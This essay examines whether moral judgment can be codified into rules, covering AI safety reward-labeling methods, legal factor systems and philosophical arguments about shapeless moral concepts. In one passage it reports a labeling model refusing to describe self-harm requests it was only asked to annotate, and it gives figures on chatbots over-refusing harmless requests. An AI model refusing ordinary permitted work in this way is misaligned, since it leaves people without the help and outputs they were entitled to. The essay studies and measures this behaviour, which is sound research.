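Mu and colleagues also compared their own labels for 518 responses with those of graders of four sizes, all using the same propositions. The last column below applies each grader's accuracy to the medical rule, giving the chance of the right verdict when volunteers knowingly take a drug that causes nausea. It assumes that all three detectors are that accurate and that their errors are independent.

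| Grader | Mean accuracy on the propositions | Chance of the right verdict in the nausea case |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 43.8% | 33% |
| Small | 68.1% | 53% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 61% |
| Largest | 93.6% | 88% |

So verdicts can go from mostly wrong to mostly right while the written rules stay the same. The difference comes from the grader's ability to recognize when the words in the rules apply. The largest grader gained this ability through far more training than the smallest, which used about 0.001% as much computing power, and nobody has written the ability down as rules.

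This does not yet show that the missing skill is moral. The smallest grader was right about apologies only 38% of the time, and spotting an apology takes no moral insight. It probably failed largely because it had trouble reading and following instructions. "Judgmental" is closer to a moral concept, since calling a response judgmental both describes and criticises it. The largest grader agreed with the researchers on that concept 91% of the time, which is slightly below its average but little sign of a special difficulty.

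The researchers tuned the grader's prompts by hand on the same 518 responses, so the 93.6% figure is probably too high. Grading errors also affected the reward less than the table might suggest. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in 5% of comparisons where the chatbot should refuse outright, 23% where it should decline with sympathy (as when a user asks about methods of self-harm), and 33% where it should answer. One likely reason is that the reward uses probabilities, which can put responses in the right order even when the yes-or-no answers are wrong.

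The most contentious decisions mostly happen outside the rules. Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on what content is unsafe. A separate moderation model then determines which requests the chatbot should answer, and human labels matched 85% of the requests it marked as ones to answer. Mu and colleagues say their method suits "easy-to-judge" propositions, and it would not be easy to judge whether a frightened patient's signature counts as consent.

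### Labels that anyone can recompute

A grader's probability comes without reasons, and someone who doubts it can only run the grader again. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) describes an alternative called Symbolic Preference Labeling, in which a language model fills in a form about each request and response, and fixed rules turn the form into a verdict.

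The form records one of ten topics, such as self-harm, deception or "benign", and nine yes-or-no attributes. Five attributes cover whether the request has a learning, historical or fictional framing, asks how to do something, or asks for step-by-step instructions. The other four cover whether the response refuses, gives substantive information, includes caveats, or points to resources such as a crisis line.

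There are eight rules. In the table, a "sensitive" topic is any topic except benign and out of scope, a "framed" request has at least one of the three framings, and an "operational" request asks for a method or steps. A response "informs" if it gives substantive information and does not refuse.

| Request | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | informs | helpful compliance |
| Benign | refuses | unjustified refusal |
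| Sensitive, framed, not operational | informs | helpful compliance |
| Sensitive, framed, not operational | refuses | unjustified refusal |
| Sensitive, operational | informs | harmful compliance |
| Sensitive, operational | refuses | justified refusal |
| Self-harm, except framed requests that are not operational | refuses but points to resources | justified refusal |
| Any | neither refuses nor informs | partial compliance |

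A fixed ranking puts helpful compliance at the top, followed by justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. When two responses to the same request get different verdicts, the one with the higher-ranked verdict is preferred, and the chatbot trains on that preference.

Lyu and Rahmani checked the rules for conflicts using a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. It found no way of filling in the form that would make two rules give different verdicts. The form can be filled in 5,120 ways (ten topics times 2⁹), and no rule covers 476 of them. These include plain questions about a sensitive topic, with no stated purpose and no request for instructions. A question about whether two cleaning products are dangerous together would presumably fall into this gap. The checks cover every way of filling in the form, but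 they can't detect a morally important difference that the form leaves out.

In one recorded case, a user supplies a passage and asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. Response A discusses the contrast, and response B declines to. The language model recorded that the topic is benign, the framing is historical, the user doesn't request a method or steps, A informs, and B refuses. The rules for benign topics classify A as helpful compliance and B as an unjustified refusal, so A is preferable. Anyone with the stored form can apply the rules without a language model, and Lyu and Rahmani reproduced all 465 labels in their training set this way.

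A critic can also see which entry to dispute. Suppose the critic thinks the topic is deception, because advertising misleads people. The request still has a historical framing and is not operational, so A is still preferred. If the critic also thinks the user is asking how to write such advertisements, A becomes harmful compliance, B becomes a justified refusal, and B is preferred instead.

To test the entries themselves, Lyu and Rahmani had six people describe 200 requests and took the most common answer for each attribute, leaving out ties.

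| Attribute of the request | Model agrees with the people's answer | κ, model and people | κ, among the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 78.6% | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Learning framing | 78.5% | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Historical framing | 96.9% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fictional framing | 100% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Asks how to do something | 93.7% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Asks for steps | 76.4% | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The topic figure is low partly because the model could choose from ten topics and the people from only four. The errors about steps are more worrying because in all 43, the model marked a request for steps where most people did not. Such an error can get an innocent history question about a sensitive topic classified as an operational request, and a good answer to it classified as "harmful compliance".

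For eight of the 200 requests, the model returned no usable form. All eight were among the 22 requests that the test data marked as both harmful and about self-harm. The model declined to provide self-harm content and encouraged the user to seek help. It filled in the form for all 19 self-harm requests that only resembled harmful ones. Lyu and Rahmani don't claim to know the cause, but the model seems to have reacted to the requests when its task was only to describe them. A detector for harm or consent could fail in the same way, and would probably do so in the most serious cases.

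The descriptions also varied with things that should not matter. In an earlier version, the model read each request together with one of the responses, and in 291 of 481 pairs it described the same request differently depending on which response it saw. Describing each request once, without the responses, removed the inconsistency and reversed 65 of the 465 labels. When two other language models described the requests and the rules stayed the same, 46 labels reversed with one model and 40 with the other.

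Lyu and Rahmani then trained a chatbot, Gemma-4-12B, on the 465 labels. Its refusal rate fell from 45.2% to 40.8% on 1,319 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and from 86.1% to 85.0% on 655 toxic requests. Training on the labels from the earlier version left the refusal rate on the harmless requests about three percentage points higher and made no detectable difference on the toxic ones. The effects are modest, and the test counts refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't", so it provides little evidence about the quality of the answers.

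In another comparison, the language model read a description of the same rules and gave its verdicts directly. It reversed 93 of 443 labels, so telling a model the rules is different from computing their results. Lyu and Rahmani acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show which labels were better.

They also distinguish between a reproducible label and a correct attribute. Recomputing a label shows that it follows from the form, but only someone who reads the request can tell whether the form describes it correctly. Similarly, if a form recorded "consent: yes, deception: no" for the poor patient who signed an hour before surgery, anyone could recompute the verdict "permissible", but they would not learn whether she really consented.

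### When the weights depend on the case

Concept bottleneck reward models use the same two steps but let the importance of each concept vary. In the version that Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, propose, there are ten concepts, including honesty, safety, helpfulness and verbosity. GPT-4o supplied the training labels by judging which of two responses did better on a concept. The reward for a response y to a request x is

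r(x, y) = Σ wₖ(x) cₖ(x, y),

where cₖ is the score for concept k and wₖ is its weight for that particular request. Honesty could count for a great deal in a medical question and for nothing in a request for a fairy tale. Nothing in the formula even stops a weight from changing sign, so it can express the variation that holists about reasons expect. But a neural network sets the weights, which means that there is no short statement of when honesty matters and how much.

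Laguna and colleagues mainly studied which concept labels are worth collecting. Choosing the most informative labels made the concept scores accurate sooner than choosing at random, but the more accurate scores did not noticeably improve the model's predictions of which response was preferred. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, delegate a different part of the judgment to a model, which they train to pick the five most important of 100 safety rules for each pair of responses.

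The large laboratories generally write their policies in ordinary language and let a model interpret them. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two responses using a written list of principles. OpenAI followed Rule Based Rewards with deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the safety policy and reasons about it before answering. In 2025 it introduced safe-completion training, which focuses more on whether the response is safe than on whether to refuse the request. Lyu and Rahmani point out that in both later methods, as in Rule Based Rewards, a language model still decides whether a response satisfies a rule.

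### Factors in legal argument

Researchers in AI and law have worked with judged concepts for decades. Two influential programs, HYPO and CATO, dealt with trade secret disputes. HYPO compared cases along dimensions that favour one side or the other, and CATO developed these into 26 factors, which are typical patterns of facts that each support one side (Zhang and Ashley, 2026, *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*). Thirteen factors favour the plaintiff, who claims that someone took a secret, and thirteen favour the defendant. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement or obtained the information through deception. It is weaker if the plaintiff told outsiders about the product or if anyone could work out the secret by taking the product apart.

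*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) defines a case as a pair (F, o), where F is the set of factors present and o is the winning side. Suppose a court decided for a plaintiff who had a nondisclosure agreement but had also talked to outsiders. A new dispute has the same two factors, and the defendant also used deception. The new plaintiff's position is at least as strong as the old one's, so a court that follows the precedent should decide the same way. But if the defendant can show that the secret was easy to work out from the product, the cases differ in the defendant's favour, and the court may decide either way, setting a new precedent.

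Ross said there was no formula for weighing one duty against another. Factor-based systems don't need a general formula, because each decision records that one set of factors outweighed another, and later courts have to follow that ranking or explain why their case is different. But these systems assume that each factor always favours the same side, which a holist would reject.

The factors vary in how much judgment they require. A clerk can check whether the defendant signed an agreement. Identifying deception takes more judgment because it raises the same questions as in the medical cases, such as whether silence counts as deception.

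### "Reasonable" and open texture

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of why applying legal words takes judgment. He considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly applies to an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it applies to a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this uncertainty in general words open texture. He argued that lawmakers can't eliminate it because they can't foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are unsettled for the cases they didn't foresee. Someone who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet may never have considered how much quiet to give up for children's fun. The meaning of "vehicle" doesn't settle that question, so whoever applies the rule to the toy car has to decide it.

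Hart and McDowell agree that hard cases will keep appearing, but Hart puts more weight on the easy ones, where a rule's words plainly apply and can guide people well. On this view, the doctor who draws spinal fluid from ward patients without asking plainly acts without consent, while the poor patient's case is borderline. The three-concept rule could then settle most medical cases, though someone would still have to judge the poor patient's.

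Lawmakers sometimes choose open-ended words deliberately. A law that requires "reasonable" care leaves the courts to work out what that means for surgeons, drivers and shopkeepers. Statutes and appeal courts often list factors for judges to consider. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (2024) describes how researchers use decision trees and other methods to find out which factors on such a list matter most in practice. This is rule extraction applied to judges' decisions instead of a neural network's. Researchers usually assume that the list stays the same, although legal concepts shift over time.

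Machines can find such factors once a judge has written about them. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable" searches, and *Silicon Formalism* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-4o and LLaMA accurately identify the key factors in judicial opinions about it. Picking out the relevant facts from raw evidence is harder, because in an opinion the judge has already selected them and explained why they matter.

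### When machines ascribe the factors

Ascribing a factor means deciding that it applies to a case. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, discusses a proposal in which machine learning ascribes the factors and a readable model uses them to explain the outcome. *Annotated insights into legal reasoning* reports that in 2009 the rules in the first such hybrid were over 90% accurate when people ascribed the factors and below 70% when a program did. The rules were the same both times, so the drop of more than 20 points came from how the program ascribed the factors.

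Language technology has improved greatly since then, but Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, still found the task difficult. They studied the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. Their legal model is a hierarchy with five main issues at the top, such as whether the trial took a reasonable time, followed by 18 intermediate factors and 34 detailed ones. They recruited 27 law students to mark which issues and intermediate factors arose in about 700 cases, and the students agreed moderately well (κ of 0.55 to 0.57). They derived labels for the detailed factors from the students' labels, then trained a neural network to predict the labels.

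| Level | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Network's F-score for factors that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main issues | 81.0% | 78.9% | 55 |
| Intermediate factors | 88.2% | 89.0% | 37 |
| Detailed factors | 88.2% | 90.0% | 38 |

The accuracy figures are high only because most factors are irrelevant to most cases. At the two finer levels, a program that always answered "does not apply" would be slightly more accurate than the network, but useless. The task was also easier than deciding a case, because the network had to predict only whether a factor was at issue, and the students had worked from the part of each judgment where the court explains its reasoning. The judges had already decided whether the trial had taken a reasonable time.

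Newer models do much better on clear examples. Zhang and Ashley generated nearly 8,000 short passages, most of them written to express one of CATO's factors, and trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three language models. The classifiers recognised every factor almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of words did nearly as well. Zhang and Ashley had also kept a passage only if a second language model, or a third when the second disagreed, confirmed its intended factor. The test therefore consisted of what Hart called plain cases, which can often be recognised by their wording.

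*Machina Pauliana* (2026) applies the division of labour to complete disputes under a Dutch law for undoing transactions that left a bankrupt debtor's creditors worse off. A language model decides whether each legal criterion is met, and a program that encodes the law computes the verdict. The researchers tested the system on ten judgments. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached the same conclusion with or without earlier cases to consult, so providing them mainly added references that a reader could check. In hard cases, the same precedent could support different but defensible answers. One of the Dutch criteria is whether the debtor knew or should have known that creditors would suffer, and "should have known" is as open to interpretation as "reasonable".

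Accuracy is no longer a strong argument for separating the rules from the reading. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) reviews results on tax law and finds that language models working alone are generally the most accurate, with DeepSeek-R1 reaching 91.8% on questions about whether a conclusion follows. Systems with explicit rules are easier to check but not clearly better. But a language model working alone may not follow the rules. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that giving models a formal version of the law made their answers more accurate, yet the models misread the formal rules, relied on unstated assumptions, and often reached the right answer without carrying out the logic. A separate program at least guarantees that the verdict follows from the factors, even if the factors are wrong.

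### Who judges, who can appeal and what record remains

| | Who decides whether a concept applies | Who can challenge the decision | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule Based Rewards | A language model | OpenAI's researchers, by rewriting the grader's prompts | A probability for each proposition, without reasons |
| Symbolic Preference Labeling | A language model | Anyone with the records, though nobody has the job of ruling on the challenge | The completed form, the rules that applied and the verdicts |
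| *Machina Pauliana* | A language model | A lawyer who checks the criteria | A true-or-false value for each criterion, sometimes with earlier cases |
| A court | A judge or jury | The losing side, within limits | Usually written reasons, although juries rarely give any |

Suppose the poor patient sues the hospital. Her lawyer argues that she had no real choice, and the hospital's lawyer points to the signed form. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) imitates this part of a trial. One language model extracts the facts for the prosecution and another for the defence, and a solver checks the results against a formal version of the law. Using two models on opposite sides makes it more likely that one of them will extract the hour before surgery as a fact, but it doesn't determine how much that hour matters.

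A judge would have to decide that and give reasons. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue in *Explaining Factor Ascription* that automated systems owe people reasons too. If a program tells the patient that she lost because she had consented, it hasn't explained the part she disputes. Having a person answer the program's questions doesn't help much either, because often only people who know how the law works in practice can answer them, as Atkinson, Collenette and colleagues note in *From Formal Models to Practical Tools*. The patient could say what she signed and when, but she would probably need a lawyer to say whether her consent was valid.

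Appeal courts are usually reluctant to revisit findings of fact, such as whether anyone threatened the patient, because the trial judge heard the witnesses. They are more willing to review the legal standard, such as whether desperation can ever make a signature invalid. If the appeal court rules that it can, the ruling changes the outcome for her and what "consent" means for later patients. In Symbolic Preference Labeling, by contrast, correcting an entry changes only the labels that depend on it. The next request gets the same definitions and the same language model unless somebody rewrites the definitions.

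## Has the judgment been codified or only moved?

The hospital and the poor patient can both accept the rule "Wrong if D, or if H and not C" and still disagree about whether the trial wronged her, because they disagree about whether she consented. A critic can generalise from her case and say that rule extraction has only moved moral judgment out of the rule and into the detector. This relocation objection has three premises and a conclusion:

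1. The rule gives a verdict only after someone or something has decided whether there was harm, consent and deception.
2. In hard cases, deciding this correctly takes the moral sensitivity of a good judge.
3. No rule in natural vocabulary captures that sensitivity.
4. So in hard cases, the verdict still depends on judgment that nobody has codified.

Premise 1 holds by design, since f(g(x)) has no value until g(x) does. Whether Premise 2 holds depends on how the concepts are defined. A clerk can apply a checklist for consent without any moral sensitivity, but the rule then permits the trial that injured the patient. If the detector instead judges whether it is fair to hold her to her signature, the verdict may improve, but only a good judge can apply the rule. The developer could avoid this problem by finding natural definitions that get the hard cases right, but according to Premise 3, there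 are none.

### The claim that moral concepts are shapeless

McDowell gave the main argument for premise 3 in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), which criticises R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, explains that McDowell takes both to split a judgment such as "that was cruel" into noticing a natural feature of the act and having an attitude towards it. If they were right, an outsider who did not share the attitude could still learn to spot the feature and so identify the same acts as cruel. McDowell doubts that this is always possible, because there may be no natural feature that all cruel acts share and other acts lack. This is the claim of shapelessness, where a concept's "shape" is whatever unites the things it applies to.

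Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes an example from Margaret Little. Kicking a dog can be cruel, and so can joking at a thin-skinned person's expense or forgetting to invite someone to a party, but the pain of an ordinary spinal tap is not cruel. Little thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. The invented doctor who draws spinal fluid without asking makes this harder, since the needle and the pain are the same as in the ordinary procedure.

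Supervenience, the principle that two acts cannot differ morally without also differing in their natural properties, does not guarantee that cruel acts share a natural pattern. Someone with unlimited time could list the natural descriptions of all cruel acts, but those descriptions might have nothing in common that would help a reader of the first thousand guess the next.

A concept can be shapeless and still have a rough natural description. Roberts allows that tact usually has something to do with other people's feelings. But it can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, to stay and attract attention, or to interrupt someone about to make a blunder. If these acts share only their tactfulness, a new word for what they share would not help an outsider. Roberts adds that nobody has a conclusive argument for or against shapelessness.

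### Finite learners and complex patterns

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that moral concepts do have a natural shape. People learn these concepts from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be inexplicable unless the examples had something in common for learners to pick up.

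Games may have in common a property made by joining many others with "or". Suppose there are only four games. The first and second share a property F₁ (perhaps both use a ball), the second and third share F₂, and the third and fourth share F₃. None of these properties covers all four games, but every game has F₁ or F₂ or F₃.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also point out that moral judgment closely follows natural facts. We think an act wrong when we hear that it broke a promise, right when we hear that it saved a life, and wrong again when we hear that it led to many other deaths. They add that words apply to things because of how those things are, so if right acts had no natural pattern, our use of one word for all of them would be arbitrary. When someone judges two things differently, people regularly demand a natural difference between them, as when they ask someone who opposes contraception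 as unnatural why spectacles are acceptable.

A detector that succeeds on new cases looks much like a pattern shared by cases of consent. It is a finite set of numbers learned from a finite set of examples. The accounts it classifies as consent all share the property that a certain calculation on their words gives a result above 0.5. If its input contained no moral terms and it agreed with good judges in every new case, consent would have a natural shape, even if nobody could describe it. Väyrynen notes that shapelessness is a claim about what is possible in principle, so a concept is not shapeless just because its natural pattern is too complex for language or thought.

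Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, holds that if the acts a moral concept applies to share a natural property, a principle can connect the property with the concept. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, replies that a pattern can exist and still be uncodifiable, as when nearly all crows are black but the next could be white. A perfect detector of consent would have no such exceptions. But the poor patient could not learn from its billions of numbers which facts about her situation counted, so it would lack the explanation that both sides expect of a principle. Such a detector would mainly support Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's view that uncodifiability reflects the limits of human beings rather than the nature of morality.

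Tsu denies that skill with a concept requires a common pattern. Drawing on Garfield, Tsu argues that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, yet nobody has produced a convincing one even for games. This argument is weaker now than in 2012, because neural networks learn patterns that nobody can state, although usually from far more examples than a child gets.

People may instead compare things with typical examples. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, participants recognised robins as birds faster than they recognised penguins as birds. Tsu credits Dancy's *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) with using these findings against Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Or people may reason with defaults, as John Horty proposes, expecting Tweety the bird to fly until they hear that Tweety is a penguin. Either account could explain why an ordinary signature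 is easy to recognise as consent and the poor patient's is not. But neither clearly removes the pattern. If birds are whatever is similar enough to a robin, they all share that degree of similarity, and a program could perhaps calculate it. Similarly, someone who reasons with defaults has to learn when those defaults fail.

Tsu also gives the example of jade. Jadeite and nephrite differ in structure and chemistry, but people consistently call both jade. All jade shares the property of being jadeite or nephrite, but Tsu thinks this sort of "or" is too trivial to codify anything. Whether an "or" is trivial seems to depend on its length. One that needed a new clause for every case would be worthless, but the "or" in the three-concept rule has only two clauses, covering deception and harm without consent, and it would be a remarkable discovery if they covered every wrong act in medical research.

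Tsu's most relevant answer for detectors is McDowell's suggestion that the acts may be united by how people respond to them. Tsu describes a grown man in a colourful costume dancing for his aged parents. A Chinese observer may see filial piety. A foreigner may notice what several such dances have in common and still have no idea why anyone calls them pious. Detectors learn from labels that record people's responses, so a detector could succeed by modelling how a community reacts, without finding anything the acts themselves share. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would object that we justify moral judgments by pointing to features of the act.

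Väyrynen questions whether shapelessness, even if true, would show anything special about morality. It may be just as hard to say which things are painful, red or horses without using those words or closely related ones. Biologists face the same problem with terms for parts of the body, since a structure can keep its role in development even when the underlying genes or molecules change. Shapelessness is also compatible with looser moral principles, such as the principle that an act with a certain natural feature is cruel if all else is equal. The comparison with non-moral terms weakens the relocation objection at premise 2, because the uncodified skill a detector relies on may not be a moral one. McDowell might accept the comparison, as he thinks even arithmetic relies on shared human practice, but the objection would then have less to do with ethics.

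### What a real detector has learned

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained the network Delphi on people's ethical judgments, for example that helping a friend is generally good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. Delphi generalised well to new situations, though with biases and inconsistencies. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) describes a simpler candidate for a moral pattern, a "moral direction" that researchers had found in the numbers BERT and GPT-3 use to represent phrases. This direction aligned well with people's ratings of what is socially acceptable.

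These systems are finite, and their weights stay fixed after training, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect of a pattern. But reading the weights explains little, and the pattern in them may not be natural. The phrase "fake news" already suggests deception. Even when a phrase contains no moral words, a language model represents it using what it learned from writing by people who do use them. People also supply the labels. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* reports the criticism that an average of moral judgments "is not inherently correct", so a detector's predictions of the average may still differ from the judgments of McDowell's good judge.

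Liga and colleagues tested 58 pairs of phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question. Without the word "morally", the attention heads behind the models' moral verdicts contributed as much to these pairs as to pairs about manners or prudence. A language model may therefore recognise harm partly with the same components that produce its moral verdicts, which would make a harm detector less independent of the verdict than the formula y = f(g(x)) suggests. They did not test a harm detector, so this is only a possibility.

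Models have also learned the reactions to irrelevant text that Shaw and colleagues found. Even neutral and pleasant passages lowered the probability of an obviously better option by 2% to 8%, averaged over the models. If a model's verdicts follow a pattern, that pattern includes the effects of irrelevant details such as a foul smell.

The argument from finite learners depends on success with new cases, and a case can look familiar but be new in substance. An earlier study found that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the wording was common in the training data. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios, so that the meaning changed much more than the text. In these examples, a negative rating means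 the act was judged immoral.

| Original and revised act | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him; to shave him | −2.94; 0.48 | −3.90; −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour gets in; an elderly mosquito | −2.36; 1.22 | −3.47; −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself; food for one's children | 2.56; −0.32 | 3.70; 3.81 |
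| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand to get information; taking his hand | −2.30; −1.16 | −3.94; −2.59 |

In the first three examples, the revisions greatly changed people's ratings but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's. In the last, its rating changed slightly more than theirs. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models would probably account for the mosquito. People also disagreed more about the revised acts, so some new cases may have no settled judgment for a detector to match.

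### An experiment without evaluative words

A better test of premise 3 would give a detector only natural facts and see whether it could go on to new kinds of case. For consent, the experiment could work like this:

1. Researchers collect several thousand accounts of people agreeing to things in drug trials, surgery, organ donation and police searches. A panel reads the full accounts and judges whether each person consented.
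2. Writers restate the accounts without evaluative words. "The doctor pressured her" becomes a report of what the doctor said, how often and when. Checkers who have not seen the panel's answers look for remaining evaluations and missing facts.
3. A detector learns from the restated accounts of trials, surgery and donation, together with the panel's answers.
4. The researchers test it on the police searches, and compare it with people who read the same restated accounts.

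Using the panel's answers is fair, because McDowell's outsider is allowed to watch how insiders use a word. The test is whether the outsider can then apply the word without their help. A pretrained language model is not an outsider, because it was trained on many arguments about consent, and removing words from the accounts would not remove what it learned from those arguments. The detector would have to be trained from scratch, perhaps on a table of facts such as the number of hours between the offer and the signature. A person who already understands consent will tend to choose helpful columns, so the table should include many that seem irrelevant.

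Liga and colleagues wrote down how they would interpret each outcome before any model saw the new pairs, and a consent study could usefully do the same. It could also borrow their method of comparing nearly identical texts, using pairs of accounts that differ in one fact, such as whether someone had an hour's notice or a week's. Another control, based on Väyrynen's argument, would be to repeat the experiment with "painful" after removing every word for pain. If detectors did equally badly with both concepts, their failure would be little evidence about morality.

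Success on the police searches would be good evidence that consent has a natural shape. The next step would be to look for a short rule in what the detector had learned, since only finding one would show that people could codify consent. If the detector did well on new drug trials but poorly on searches, it might have learned only what typical consent looks like in medicine.

If the detector failed, that would be weaker evidence for McDowell, because it might only need more examples. Schröder and colleagues cite a proof that it is computationally infeasible to find, from observations alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input. That proof is about the difficulty of finding a pattern, so Jackson, Pettit and Smith could accept it and still maintain that a pattern exists.

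### When moving the judgment helps

Someone can accept the relocation objection and still think the rule is worth having. Replacing "Was this wrong?" with narrower questions is a gain if people agree more about the answers and can trace a bad verdict to a particular mistake.

The evidence is mixed on whether people agree more about narrower questions. The annotators in *Moral Safety in LLMs* agreed almost perfectly about who would benefit but rather poorly about what to do. The annotators for Liga and colleagues, however, agreed more about which version of a phrase was better than about whether the difference was moral, prudential or something else. Their result suggests that a narrower question is not automatically easier to agree on, but the phrases had fairly obvious answers, so it does not show what would happen in hard cases.

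The three-concept rule can also fail to reduce disagreement. When everyone agrees that there was harm and no deception, the verdict depends only on consent, so two people who apply the rule will disagree about the verdict exactly as often as they disagree about consent. In the poor patient's case, the rule helps by identifying what the hospital and her lawyer should argue about.

The clearer benefit is that mistakes are easier to trace. Shaw and colleagues also gave models posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and scored the moral values that the responses invoked, such as care and fairness. Irrelevant text changed verdicts, but the average scores typically changed by less than 2%. So a model can change its verdict while its stated reasons stay much the same, although changes in individual responses could cancel out in an average. With yes-or-no concepts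 and a separate rule, the verdict can change only if at least one concept value does, and someone can check that value against the case.

The rule can have these benefits without being complete. A hospital could use it to settle clear cases and send any case with disputed consent to a committee. But staff may come to treat a "yes" in the consent column as a fact they no longer need to think about.

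### Specification in bioethics

Medical ethics has a version of this problem. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress wrote the field's most influential textbook around four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not doing harm) and justice. These principles can conflict, as when a patient refuses a treatment that would help. Early editions relied on balancing the principles case by case, which critics found arbitrary. Later editions also use specification, a method that the philosopher Henry Richardson named and defined.

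Specifying a principle means adding clauses about who should do what, when, where, how or to whom. Anything that satisfies the specified version must also satisfy the original. "Respect autonomy", for example, can become an instruction to follow the advance directives that patients wrote while competent. If a patient refuses treatment, further clauses can cover whether the patient is competent and how certain the benefit is. Richardson hopes that after enough specification, it will often be obvious what to do.

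Furlan thinks the work has no natural end, because each clause contains words that need interpreting, and when two specifications conflict, someone has to write a third. Furlan expects the result to resemble the US tax code, with its 70,000 pages of rules. For example, a developer specifying "consent" for the poor patient might require "enough time to decide", and would then have to say how much time is enough. A minimum of twenty-four hours is clear, but it would invalidate the consent of someone who needs surgery tonight, and an exception for emergencies would need a definition of "emergency".

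Furlan also argues that complete specification is impossible because there are potentially infinitely many combinations of natural facts. The conclusion does not follow from that alone, since a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases. The rule "add 2" does, and so would a rule that nobody may operate on a person who has said no. Furlan needs the stronger claim that the exceptions are endless and too varied for any finite set of clauses to cover, and Furlan and the generalists disagree about that claim.

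Furlan also objects that specification depends on earlier decisions about which principle matters more. When a developer extracts a rule by fitting it to a thousand verdicts, the people who gave the verdicts have already weighed the considerations, and the rule summarises the results. This avoids an arbitrary ranking by the developer, but the rule gives no guidance on a conflict that the thousand cases did not include.

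In practice, people can stop specifying a rule once those who use it apply its words in the same way. Beauchamp and Childress accept that specification has to end somewhere and some dilemmas may remain. Furlan takes the endless regress of specification as a reason to rely on sensitivity and good judgment instead of more rules. But the regress shows only that clauses cannot replace judgment completely. A hospital that adopts a 24-hour rule with an emergency exception leaves fewer questions to judgment than one that asks its staff to respect autonomy.

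### How the rules fare against each demand

The verdict differs from one particularist demand to another. A demand counts as "missed" if no existing concept-level rule has met it, though a future rule might.

| Position | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| McDowell | Missed | Natural definitions that anyone can apply go wrong in hard cases, and better detectors learn from people who already have the sensitivity |
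| Ross | Missed | Fitted rules settle the kinds of conflict in their data, but a new kind needs someone to weigh the duties again |
| McNaughton (1988) | Missed, apart from a narrow partial success | The formula that Kwon and colleagues used for property damage needs only amounts of money, but it predicts approval in one type of story |
| McNaughton and Rawling (2000) | Missed in natural vocabulary; otherwise untouched | They accept some intra-moral principles, so a rule that works only with judged concepts is no threat to them |
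| Little (2000) | Missed | No extracted rule comes with a list of exceptions that anyone knows to be complete |
| Holton (2002) | Missed | Agrawal and colleagues could stop after four rounds of additions, but their dilemmas used a fixed set of ingredients |
| Dancy (2004) | Untouched | A rule can match every verdict of a judge who has no need of it |

The verdict on McDowell is provisional because nobody has run the experiment without evaluative words. His critics also don't have to codify every moral concept to make progress. If natural definitions of harm and deception worked on new kinds of case and only those of consent failed, the uncodified part of this rule would be much smaller than one would expect from McDowell's picture of virtue as a single complex sensitivity.

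Dancy's position is harder to test by extracting rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares principles to crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need and that might even lead people into error. Finding a rule that fits such a person's verdicts would not show that they relied on it. Evidence against Dancy would have to concern how people think. It would count against him if people who rejected all principles became unable to give consistent reasons for their judgments, or could not learn from one case how to judge the next.
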